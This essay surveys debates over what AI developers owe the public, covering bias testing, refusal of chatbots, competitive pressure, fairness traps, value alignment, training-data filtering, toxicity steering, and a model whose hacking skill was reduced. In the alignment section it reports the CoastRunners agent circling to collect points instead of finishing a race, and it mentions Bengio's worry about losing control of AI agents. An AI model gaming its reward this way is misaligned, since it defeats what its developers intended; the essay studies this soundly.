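People who agree that developers owe something can still disagree about how much. Suppose a company plans an assistant to screen job applications. Under a duty to mitigate and document, the company may build it but must test it for unequal treatment, reduce any it finds and publish a record of the remaining faults. A duty to limit what is built might rule out that design but allow a tool that checks whether applicants hold a required licence and leaves judgments of merit to people. A duty to refrain would forbid the company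 to build or use such models at all.

The argument from harm mainly supports mitigation, because it covers only harm that developers can reasonably avoid. It supports limits if mitigation fails and the harm is serious. The argument from consent could support either. The Apertus project respected website owners' opt-outs and still trained its models, but asking every writer for permission first would leave a much smaller corpus, perhaps too small for a general-purpose model.

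Gebru favours limits. She objects even to calls to "slow down" AI, because they imply that there is only one path and the only choice is how fast to follow it. She wants small organisations around the world to develop small models for particular tasks. These models are easier to test because their developers know what people will use them for. But each one needs funding, so there may be no model for people with unusual needs.

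### The case for refusal

Bender and Muldowney support refusing to use chatbots. They argue that people who acknowledge the harms but defend "responsible" use end up helping companies that are "clearly bad actors". They doubt that careful users can know they are safe, and think these users set a risky example for others. They say they are criticizing the companies and their systems, not the users' personal ethics.

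Bender and Muldowney's refusal is narrower than it first appears. They advise people to stop treating "AI" as a single thing and to judge each technology separately. They approve of optical character recognition, which turns images of printed pages into text, and note that it improves with better language models. They object to general text generators, and deny that a generator's ability to do the same job justifies using it.

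Bray refuses to use language models for different reasons. He grants that one with suitable software around it can write good, reliable code faster than he can, but he objects to the unpaid use of people's work, the energy consumption and the effect on workers. He sees no path to ethical AI at present, but he follows each objection with "Maybe I'm wrong". Royalties might deal with the unpaid use of people's work. The energy use might be tolerable if heavy use of the models stays within a few fields such as coding and mathematics, and governments might force companies to change.

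The best reply to both is that refusing to build a chatbot can also harm people. If it would give sound health advice to someone who cannot reach a doctor, declining to build it leaves that person worse off. Bray expects to spend days writing tedious tests that a computer could write for him, but he has chosen that burden for himself. A developer who refrains makes the choice for other people, including some of the vulnerable people the ethical arguments are supposed to protect.

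Bender and Muldowney answer that a real need does not prove that a chatbot meets it, or that the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. They ask people to consider other ways to meet the need, at least in part. On scientific results, they say that enthusiasts lump different technologies together and rely on exaggerated press coverage. Demanding evidence is fair, but the evidence may support using the model, as Bray concedes it does in programming.

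A better defence of refusal is that a benefit to one person does not justify a wrong to another. A thief who gives the money to a hospital still owes it to the victim. But this defence supports refusal only while the wrong remains, and Bray himself describes a way to pay the writers. Refusal therefore makes more sense as a personal decision, or as a protest until companies change, than as a permanent duty for everyone who might build a model.

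### If a safeguard is impossible

Nobody can guarantee that a model trained on human writing will be free of bias. If people cannot have a duty to do the impossible, developers have no duty to remove all bias. They can still have a duty to reduce it, to disclose what remains, and to keep the model from being used for decisions it makes badly, because they can do all of those things.

Claims that an error was unavoidable also need checking. Nissenbaum counted "bugs" among her barriers to accountability because programmers spoke of errors as natural hazards for which nobody was to blame. Cooper and colleagues reply that the line between unavoidable and careless errors moves, since a new debugging tool can make it careless to leave in an error that was once unavoidable. The excuse is more plausible in machine learning, because even a well-trained model makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues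 imagine a skin cancer detector that its developers expect to be right 94 per cent of the time. If it does much worse in use, the developers may still call the failure a bug when the cause was negligence. Publishing the expected error rate beforehand makes that excuse harder to defend.

The lack of a technical solution can strengthen the duty to protect other people. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed the methods behind today's models, said in September 2026 that leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). If he is right, the companies can still decide not to release a product that they cannot make safe. But not every harm that a company cannot prevent is a reason to withhold a product. Carmakers cannot prevent all road deaths, and most people still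 accept cars, so someone has to judge how much harm is too much.

### If competitors carry on

Companies can also argue that restraint is pointless because a rival will sell much the same model with fewer safeguards, and people will be harmed anyway. Joe Benton left the safety team at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

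Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, calls on safety-minded staff to resign from the companies that build the most advanced models. He worries more about losing control of AI agents than about bias or energy, but the reasoning about rivals is the same. Some people argue that the United States must build self-improving AI before China does, and each American company claims that only it would use the technology morally. Bengio rejects both arguments because he thinks no company and neither country is prepared to build AI safely. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, on colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

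That kind of resignation helps keep the race going, since each participant continues because the others will. But Bengio's historical example also shows how hard it is to stop. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control, and the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would stop first.

Bengio's own proposal faces a similar objection. If the people who care most about safety leave, the company may carry on without them. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that the public lacks, but he answers that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model. He also has an interest in the matter, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit AI developer that needs staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns,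 warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that some important staff who have stayed at Anthropic have also openly backed the idea that the industry could be heading for disaster.

Competition is a weak objection to cheap safeguards. Testing a hiring assistant for unequal treatment costs very little compared with training a model, and a rival's failure to test is no excuse for skipping it. A clerk who takes a bribe is still to blame even if a colleague would have taken it instead. Competition is a stronger objection to expensive measures, such as abandoning a profitable model, because a company that goes bankrupt can no longer protect anyone.

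Even then, the company is in a better position than the people who walked past the trapped man. It knows who its rivals are and can press for rules that bind them all, whereas the passers-by did not know about each other and none of them could have fetched the rest alone. In October 2026 Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Bengio doubts that governments will regulate enough in time, even though the companies themselves ask for it. A company that asks for common rules still owes the safeguards it can manage on its own while it waits.

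## The case that safeguards are technical work

A company can put some safeguards in place even if its staff never agree on what they owe to anyone, which is much of the appeal of treating safeguards as technical work. An engineer who closes a gap in interview rates helps the applicants whether she acts from a sense of justice or because her manager told her to. Three other arguments support the view: developers can break harms down into defects and measure them, they have already reduced some of those defects, and companies often gain from doing so.

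### From harms to defects

"Bias" is too vague a word for an engineer to work with. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (2025) argues that people need a precise concept of bias before they can deal with unfairness. Engineers usually get one by choosing something to count. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, give the example of a university that trains a program on its past admissions decisions. If the staff undervalued women, the program will probably do the same. The engineers might define fairness as admitting men and women at equal rates. They can then change the training data, the learning method or the final scores until the program meets that definition. The simplest fix is to raise every woman's score by the same amount, which may reduce accuracy only slightly.

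Once a defect is measured, other people can check the result and compare remedies. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that several commercial face-analysis programs were much less accurate for women and for people with darker skin. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) recounts that Microsoft and IBM then reported better accuracy for those groups. Newer language models also no longer favoured White names in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, though most overcorrected and treated them less favourably than other names.

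This method works best when the defect is a mistake. In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Zajko (2020) points out that people use "bias" to describe both inaccurate results and undesirable ones. A program that misreads dark-skinned women's faces is inaccurate, and better data can help. An image search for a mostly male occupation that returns mostly men may be accurate, and some people will still object. Developers can aim for a more even mix of pictures, but they can't determine from the data alone whether they should.

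Testers also need to know beforehand which groups to check, as Bender and colleagues warned. Otherwise, as a technology worker quoted by Buyl and De Bie put it, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

### When the fix pays

Companies have commercial reasons besides public anger to fix their models. Using less energy can lower their electricity bills. Employers don't want software that rejects good applicants, and the discrimination claims against Workday give its competitors a reason to test their own products. A safeguard that pays for itself may also last longer than one that depends on a few committed employees, who can leave or lose their jobs.

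These incentives are weak when the victims cannot see what happened. An applicant whom a model rejects cannot know how it would have treated her under another name. The incentives are weaker still when the victims are not customers, such as people who live with the effects of the emissions. Zajko argues that the ideas that win lasting support in the AI industry tend to serve powerful interests. This may be too sweeping, since a company can profit from a fix that also helps poor people. Even so, the commercial argument cannot replace an ethical obligation, because it shows only that developers will sometimes meet their obligations for other reasons.

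### Weinberg's technological fix

The argument about values is much older than language models. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American nuclear research centre, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965 (Johnston, 2018, *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*). In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) reasoned that a social problem exists because many individuals behave in ways that harm society, so solving it means persuading them all to behave differently. Solving a technical problem, he argued, requires far fewer people to make up their minds.

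His main example was contraception. A woman must be motivated to take the pill every day, but she has to accept an intra-uterine device only once. He also praised Ralph Nader's observation that safer cars would reduce road deaths faster than a campaign for careful driving. For water shortages, he wanted nuclear plants to desalinate seawater so that Californians would not have to use less water. He had the technologist ask what right a water expert has to deny people green lawns and swimming pools. This is a moral argument for the technological fix, which leaves people free to live as they like.

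The reasoning applies easily to language models. Nobody can persuade all the millions of people who wrote the prejudiced text on the web to take it back, but one laboratory can retrain a model in a few months.

Weinberg was too optimistic about some of his fixes. He expected huge nuclear desalting plants on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years, and they did not appear. He suggested that the hydrogen bomb was the nearest thing to a fix for war, while admitting that the resulting peace was fragile. He also conceded that fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. He wrote that "Technology will never replace social engineering", but he thought it gives society more options and more time. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) describes him as guarded when writing for social scientists and optimistic when speaking to engineering graduates.

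A less biased model helps nobody if the company releases a cheaper one instead. Weinberg's argument shows that a safeguard can work without the public changing its values, but the people who run the company may still have to change theirs before they adopt it.

### A strong version and a moderate one

The engineering position has a strong version and a moderate one. On the strong version, developers need no ethical commitment, because measurement and self-interest will lead them to build safeguards. On the moderate version, developers owe other people safeguards and meet that duty by doing the engineering well.

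It is hard to find anyone who defends the strong version in print. Weinberg's concessions rule him out. The retired computer scientist Pedro Domingos does not defend it either, though he may sound like a supporter. *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020), a blog post, quotes an article in which he welcomed decisions by algorithms "that are mathematically incapable of bias". He was therefore denying that there is a defect for engineers to fix.

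Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, is another doubtful example of this view. In 2020 a program meant to sharpen blurred photographs turned Barack Obama's face into a white man's, and LeCun explained on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Hundreds of people joined the argument that followed. Some defended his statement as a technical explanation, and others accused him of ignoring Black scholars whose work had gone well beyond biased data. LeCun was explaining the cause of the bias and did not deny that developers have obligations. Zajko warns, however, that developers can use such explanations to blame something outside their own work. Developers also choose the data, so the explanation does not excuse them.

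The moderate version has clearer support. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (2020), a technical survey, calls it an "illusion" that technical solutions alone will eliminate bias, but says that proposing safeguards is a "key responsibility" of the technology's creators. Gallegos and colleagues admit that their catalogue of methods for language models leans towards "a technical solutionist perspective". They warn that technical repairs can create an illusion of progress without addressing the causes of injustice.

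People may act on the strong version out of habit more often than they believe it. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review that compares software engineering with the human sciences, found 20 articles that criticise AI practitioners for treating social problems as technical ones. Many of those practitioners might not accept the critics' description.

### What abstraction leaves out

The moderate version works for a bridge because the builder owes people a result that engineers can test. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, doubt that fairness is such a result. Computer science students learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it. Selbst and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat fairness this way, because fairness is a property of a whole institution, such as a court, not of a program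 the court uses. They describe five "traps" that follow from this mistake. Their main example is software that estimates whether a defendant released before trial will fail to return to court.

The *framing trap* is to leave out part of the system that produces the outcome. Here the missing part is the judge, who decides after seeing the program's score. Suppose the program recommends release for 60 of every 100 Black defendants and 60 of every 100 White defendants. If the judge follows all the recommendations for White defendants but overrules a third of those for Black defendants, 60 White defendants are released but only 40 Black defendants are. The program has met its target, but the court's decisions are still unfair. Tests of language models in hiring have the same gap because they record the model's answers but not whom the employer interviews.

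A program that works in one setting can do harm in another, a problem called the *portability trap*. If hiring software wrongly passes a weak applicant, the employer loses an hour on an interview, but if court software wrongly labels someone high-risk, that person may stay in jail. Engineers should therefore worry about different errors in the two settings, even if the mathematics is identical. Language models are especially prone to this problem because developers sell one model for more purposes than they could list.

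The *formalism trap* is mistaking a formula for the whole of a social concept. An employer who dismisses a woman because of her race breaks the law, but may be free to dismiss her for a different reason. She loses her job either way, so a formula that compares only outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases. Choosing any single definition also means taking a side in a dispute, as Bender and colleagues argued, and a definition fixed in code stays the same when people change their minds.

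Software can also change the behaviour of the people around it, which Selbst and colleagues call the *ripple effect trap*. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous. Defendants may lie on the questionnaire used to calculate it. A court that sees such scores every day may come to care more about danger than rehabilitation.

Finally, the *solutionism trap* is to forget that the best solution may involve no technology. A court system could, for example, release most people charged with non-violent crimes without scoring them. Selbst and colleagues advise developers to consider this trap first, before they design anything. If the law requires a score, as Pennsylvania's does at sentencing, they should go on to the other four traps.

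Much of this is advice about doing engineering better. Selbst and colleagues, some of whom are computer scientists, recommend pilot studies to find out how judges respond, and clear records of what a program is for. A developer who holds the moderate version can accept this advice and test more of the system. The formalism trap is harder to answer with more testing, because some duties concern how people make a decision rather than the result. If a defendant has a right to challenge the evidence against her, a more accurate score does not satisfy that right, because her lawyer must be able to contest the score before the judge.

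### What computer scientists say in reply

Abebe and colleagues share the critics' view that technology cannot fix injustice by itself, but they think formal definitions have a political advantage. A social worker who has to act in "the best interests of the child" can hide a prejudice behind the phrase. A program's designers have to state their goal exactly, so others can dispute it.

They give the example of subsidies for households at risk of losing income. Let pᵢ be the probability that family i falls into serious difficulty. One reasonable goal is to minimise Σ pᵢ, the expected number of families in difficulty. Another is to minimise max pᵢ, the risk to the worst-off family. Suppose there is enough money to help one family, cutting either the Khans' risk from 90 to 80 per cent or the Smiths' from 50 to 10. Under the first goal, the money should go to the Smiths, because the total falls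 by 40 points instead of 10. Under the second, it should go to the Khans, because their risk is the highest either way. Officials who had promised only to "help families in need" might not notice that they had to choose between these goals.

Technical knowledge can also be a reason not to build something. The American immigration agency ICE planned to use an algorithm to predict whether visa applicants would contribute to society. Computing scholars wrote that no computational method could reliably measure this, and ICE later abandoned the plan.

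Abebe and colleagues admit that measurement has its own dangers. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a selection rate for one group that is less than 80 per cent of another's as strong evidence of discrimination. The rule began as a warning sign, but some employers now treat it as the target and overlook other kinds of discrimination. Buyl and De Bie go further, listing eight limits on technical fairness that they do not expect AI research to remove on its own. They still think the techniques are worth having, provided that nobody treats them as a guarantee.

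### Repairing what should not exist

In a talk at the Carnegie Council in May 2018, the legal scholar Julia Powles made a more basic objection, calling work on bias a diversion because it narrows the problem to something computers can solve and leaves less room to ask whether anyone should build the system. For example, she called it a "rather perverse" solution to make the faulty face programs more accurate for Black women, because the police could then watch Black women more effectively. She developed the objection with Helen Nissenbaum in an essay later that year.

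Later critics have taken up the point. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), also about facial recognition, warns that "improvement can become entrenchment", because a more accurate system is more credible. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* notes that the proposed methods for removing bias address only some kinds, and that focusing on them is likely to draw attention away from other harms.

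The history of facial recognition only partly supports this. The companies did improve their programs, as Powles feared. But Abebe and colleagues also report that Buolamwini and Gebru's study led to further research and campaigning, and that governments then restricted the technology. Several American cities banned their police from using it. The study's measurements therefore helped people who wanted to get rid of the technology as well as those who wanted to repair it.

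When campaigners complained that security cameras did not work, the sociologist Kevin Haggerty suggested a useful test by asking whether they would be thrilled if the cameras did. An abusive police force would be more dangerous with flawless facial recognition than with the faulty kind. But a hiring assistant that judged every applicant accurately and equally would remove most of what applicants complain about, though some people would still object to a machine making the choice. Powles's argument is therefore strong against surveillance, including surveillance with language models, and weaker against uses where errors cause most of the harm.

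### The technical and normative parts of alignment

An engineer might answer Powles that other people should decide what to build and which values it should follow. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, examined this division of labour in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). "Alignment" means getting AI systems to act in line with human values. The technical part is how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it should, and the normative part is which values to encode, if any.

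A program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners failed for purely technical reasons. Researchers trained it to get the highest score it could, and it went in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. Everyone agreed that it should have finished. There is no such agreement about how a chatbot should discuss abortion, and developers cannot learn what they should want by getting better at training it.

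Gabriel calls the idea that engineers can solve the technical part first and add any values they like later the "simple thesis". He doubts it, because the technical method may favour some values over others. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This resembles utilitarianism, the theory that people should produce the greatest total happiness. It fits less well with rights, which forbid some acts however large the total. If a cruel joke about one user earns a point from each of 99 others and loses one from its victim, the total is 98 and training will encourage the joke, even though a right not to be humiliated would rule it out.

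The thesis may still be partly true. Apertus steered one of its models towards a written charter at the end of training, which suggests that developers can add some values late. Gabriel also thinks AI developers should aim for designs open to many different values, but expects this to take work.

Developers cannot avoid the choice by training a model to copy human behaviour either, because they would have to decide whose behaviour to use and whether to leave out people who are plainly cruel. People's behaviour may also be wrong. Gabriel concludes that there are "limits to what can be done by technologists alone", but does not want philosophers to encode the one true morality instead. The task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept as fair.

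Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, add that most technical work imagines one person giving instructions to one system, but a model's behaviour affects many people who want different things. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) holds that the technical and value parts of alignment cannot be solved separately, since technique without values would be a means without an end. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) is more critical, and treats alignment as a class of problems that arise in different social settings rather than as merely a technical problem or a search for the "correct" values. For example, an employer, an applicant and a regulator may each want something different from the same hiring assistant, and a developer who satisfies one may fail another.

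The moderate version is incomplete, because engineering can fulfil a duty only after somebody has decided what the duty requires. Engineers may decide part of this without meaning to when they choose a method.

### Removing personal data from a corpus

Much of the work of removing personal data from a training corpus is technical. A program can find most email addresses and phone numbers by their format. It is much harder to detect that a sentence about the illness of "the baker's wife on Mill Lane" describes a real woman. Engineers have to choose whether to delete a page that contains personal details or replace the details with neutral markers. They can measure how many details the program misses and how much harmless text it removes. If a corpus contains ten million phone numbers and the program catches 99 per cent of them, 100,000 remain. The engineers can then try to get the trained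 model to reproduce some of these.

Other decisions are moral. Someone has to decide whether a government minister's office number deserves the same protection as a private person's, and whether a woman who posted her address on a forum in 2009 agreed to its use in training. A stricter filter protects more people, but it may also remove biographies or testimony in which victims name their abusers. Someone must also judge whether 100,000 missed phone numbers are few enough, and the company will accept that total more easily than the people whose numbers were missed.

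Privacy can also conflict with fairness. Buyl and De Bie point out that almost all methods of measuring bias need sensitive information, such as ethnicity. A developer who removes it everywhere will find it harder to check how the model treats different groups, yet people who have suffered discrimination may have good reason not to reveal it. A developer can ease this conflict technically by removing the information from the corpus and asking volunteers to supply theirs for a separate test, but engineering cannot determine how much to ask of the volunteers. The European Commission made one such decision when it included a provision in its draft AI Act allowing the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems.

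*Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) recounts Nissenbaum's warning that increasingly sophisticated anonymization can distract people from systems that respect privacy but still do harm. A developer could remove every name and phone number from a corpus and still produce a model that marks down job applicants from one group, so passing a privacy test is not evidence that the model is safe to use in hiring.

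## Choosing and filtering the training text

Besides personal data, developers try to remove spam, broken pages, abuse and duplicates from web text before training. Every filter also removes some good text. People disagree about how much filtering is right, and researchers have tested parts of the dispute by training models on different text.

### From crawl to corpus

The crawler largely determines whose writing can enter the corpus. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from Common Crawl's pages for April 2019. They looked up where 175,000 of its pages were hosted, and just over half were in the United States. India had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States and Nigeria had 0.03 per cent, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Websites often use servers abroad, so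 the true gaps may be smaller. The crawl also misses most of what people write on closed platforms such as Facebook.

Developers then sort the pages by language. For C4, a program estimated the probability that each page was in English, and the developers kept only pages that scored at least 0.99. A post by a Nigerian blogger who mixes English with Yoruba could easily score lower. Dodge and colleagues note that such programs work much better for English than for other languages, so a corpus in a smaller language is likely to lose more good text at this step.

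Simple rules remove menus, buttons and other clutter. The rules used for C4 deleted every line that did not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and every page with fewer than five sentences. These rules also delete many poems and short forum replies. The clean-up reduced about 1.1 billion pages classified as English to 395 million.

A quality classifier is a program that scores each page by how closely it resembles text the developers already consider good. OpenAI used one for GPT-3 to keep web pages that were similar to its other sources. Filtering and removing duplicates cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. Such a filter favours people whose writing resembles the chosen examples. Other quality tests have narrower aims. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) dropped documents with too many improbable words in order to remove bad scans. This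 test removes pages that have "tbe" for "the" throughout, but it might also remove pages written in an unusual dialect.

Removing duplicates does the least harm of these steps. Models learn less from repeated text and are more likely to memorise it, so removing duplicates also protects people whose contact details appear on many copies of a page. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90 per cent of their 20-word sequences. Suppose a newspaper corrects one word in a 1,000-word article. This changes at most 20 of the article's 981 sequences, so the two versions count as duplicates, and the filter may keep the uncorrected one.

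Finally, developers decide how much of each source to use. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each of their larger sources and gave more weight to the sources whose models scored well on tests of knowledge and common sense. They repeated the best sources up to six times. Under this method, a source's weight depends only on test scores, which a community's letters or jokes may not raise.

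The mix can also affect how a model describes people. Dodge and colleagues found that 73.2 per cent of the positive and negative words near "Jewish" in C4 were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent near "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera. A model built on C4 showed the same preference when the researchers asked it questions such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. They did not show that the text caused the model's bias. Testing that would require changing the mix and retraining the model.

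### The banned words

C4's filters included the list of about 400 banned words that Bender and colleagues criticised. The list's compilers had wanted to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. When the list wrongly blocks a word there, the user loses one suggestion, but in C4 a single banned word removed the whole page. Selbst and colleagues would call this a portability trap, because a tool that was harmless in a search engine did damage when it was reused to filter training text.

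The list removed about 30 million of the remaining 395 million pages, or 8 per cent. Those pages held 21 per cent of the text, because a long page is more likely to contain a banned word. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that were kept. The list was therefore more likely to remove a long medical article than a short advertisement.

Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the removed pages and used a program to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers also read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22 per cent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 per cent of the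 "gay" pages to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Some of these discussed same-sex marriage. Most pages in this small sample, though, were the sort that the list's users wanted to remove.

The differences between dialects were larger:

| Variety of English | Share of pages the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Dodge and colleagues got these figures from a program trained to recognize the dialects using 60 million tweets and American census data. The program may be less accurate on web pages, and it classifies wording, not authors. Still, a sixfold difference is too large to dismiss as noise. One cause is that the list includes some words that are insults when outsiders use them but ordinary among friends.

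However, the banned words explain only part of the shortage. African American English makes up 0.07 per cent of the pages in the finished corpus. By the researchers' figures, restoring every page that the list removed would raise this to about 0.11 per cent. Most of the shortage therefore came from earlier steps, or from how people choose to write on the web. A developer who drops the list fixes a defect, but the model will still be trained on very little of the dialect.

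Dodge and colleagues advise against word lists altogether. A list removes harmless pages and misses any abuse that avoids the banned words. It therefore fails as engineering, whatever one thinks developers owe to speakers of a dialect. The researchers found the failure because they asked whose writing the list had removed, and checking only that the swear words were gone would not have revealed it.

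### Should a model reflect language as people use it?

Goldberg questions the aim of such filters as well as their accuracy. He argues that a language model may properly reflect how people write, including the slurs they use. A model trained on text without slurs cannot recognise them, so it would be useless for moderating abuse. Historians who use models to compare old texts need models that reflect the prejudices in those texts. Novelists also need offensive language, as in Salinger's swearing and Bukowski's misogynist stories. Goldberg accepts that many products should not produce such language, but suggests blocking it in the product instead of the model. A homework helper for children and a tool for moderators could then use the same model under different rules.

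In experiments reported in 2023, Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of a training corpus made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects.

A reader of Goldberg's essay replied that Goldberg had defended a model of real language use, but that a model trained on unfiltered web text may not be one. The web over-represents some people, and a model can exaggerate the patterns it learns. Rogers (2021) centres her argument on this problem in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*. She counts any decision about what goes into a corpus as curation, even a decision to take whatever the crawler finds, so in her view developers can choose only how much thought to give it. She contrasts this with the British National Corpus, whose makers carefully balanced many kinds of speech and writing. A corpus of British English collected only in London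 would misrepresent the country, however large it was.

Rogers is right that unfiltered does not mean neutral. But this does not settle what to do about slurs, because Goldberg could agree that every corpus is a selection and still want his to include slurs. Rogers calls his argument "completely valid" for research on how people write. For products, she thinks the natural mix of text is often wrong. Most questions people ask in daily life are about the time, the weather and the like, and a question-answering system trained only on those would work poorly.

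Her paper answers five other objections to curation. An anonymous reviewer had told her that modern corpora are so big that they are "the entire data universe" rather than samples. She replies that nobody has collected all human speech and writing, and that nobody should, because of privacy and the law. Anything less is a sample, and people with poor internet access are missing from it.

Some researchers would rather correct the model than the data. Rogers accepts that this may work better and calls it an empirical question. She adds that these researchers would still have to choose text carefully to test whether the correction had worked.

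Others object that curation goes against the history of AI, in which systems improved as people stopped writing rules by hand and let programs learn from data. Rogers answered in 2021 that such systems were still brittle, and that success at chess and Go, which have fixed rules, would not carry over to the social world. Later progress has weakened this reply more than the other four, because models have become far more capable, partly through much larger corpora. But her argument still applies to social bias, since a model's skill at mathematics does not show that its corpus treats people fairly.

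Rogers answers the complaint that no dataset can be perfect by saying that it can still be better. The hardest objection is that nobody agrees on what "better" means. Discrimination by skin tone exists in both India and the United States, for example, but in India it is tied to caste and class. Rogers agrees that nobody should impose one set of values on everyone, and asks developers to publish their choices so that users can judge them. Publication helps a customer who can switch to another product, but does much less for a job applicant, who cannot choose which model screens her application.

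Rogers also explains why these choices matter to people who never use a model. Humans learn language from what they read, and by 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day. If a model rarely uses a dialect, or uses it only in insults, people who read its output will see less of the dialect or learn to associate it with insults.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) raised the question of whether a model can ever fully "forget" toxic text. Further training made the models less likely to produce abuse unprompted, but some prompts could still bring it out. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately included toxic text in the training data because they suspected that a model with a clear internal representation of toxicity would be easier to correct.

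Their reasoning concerns how a model stores concepts. Researchers can often represent a concept as a direction in the model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than it has room for, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where v is a direction of length one. The value is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. If toxicity overlaps heavily with medicine, pushing the model away from toxicity will also damage its medical answers. In a very small test model, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped more with the others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples of it.

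They then trained a series of models with a billion parameters each on the same amount of C4, which served as the clean text. To this they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25 per cent of each model's training text. They gave the models 3,000 prompts from a collection about minority groups and used an automated tool to score the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 100. The table compares the model trained without 4chan posts with the one whose training text was 10 per cent 4chan posts, before and after several kinds of correction.

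| Correction | C4 only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it generates text. The 4chan model was more toxic than the comparison model before correction but less toxic after every type of correction, though the difference was small when both were corrected by training on good examples.

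Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so its toxicity score of 2.6 is weaker evidence than the result for weak steering. With weak steering, the 4chan model had a prediction error of 2.65, where lower is better. The C4 model's toxicity fell to 28.3 only with medium steering, which raised its error to 2.72, and it was still more toxic than the weakly steered 4chan model. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10 per cent made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the C4 model.

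Li and colleagues overstate their result when they say they have answered the question of whether to filter toxic text. Their models were trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, while large models are now trained on trillions. They also studied only toxicity, which automated tools do not always score correctly. But the experiment undermines the assumption that removing bad text is always safer, and it supports Goldberg's view that a model should learn what a slur is. It also counts as curation in Rogers's sense, since the researchers chose the forum and measured how much of its text they used.

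The benefit depends on somebody applying the steering, which a company can ensure if it runs the model on its own computers. If it publishes the model's parameters, anyone can download them and leave the steering out, which gives them a more toxic model than if the company had filtered the training text.

### Hacking material and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning that anybody can download its parameters. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at breaking into software during training, though nobody had set out to teach it this. The company traced the skill to security material in a late stage of training on text and to security exercises in the trial-and-error training that followed. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

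Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. For each task, the model received a program's source code, a working copy of the program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, for example in the Linux kernel. It had three attempts to take control of the program. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 per cent. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

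The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. One likely reason is that finding flaws in programs draws on the same skills as writing programs, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. Another is that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to the announcement on Kimi's website, so it still had whatever K3 had learned about security from its original corpus.

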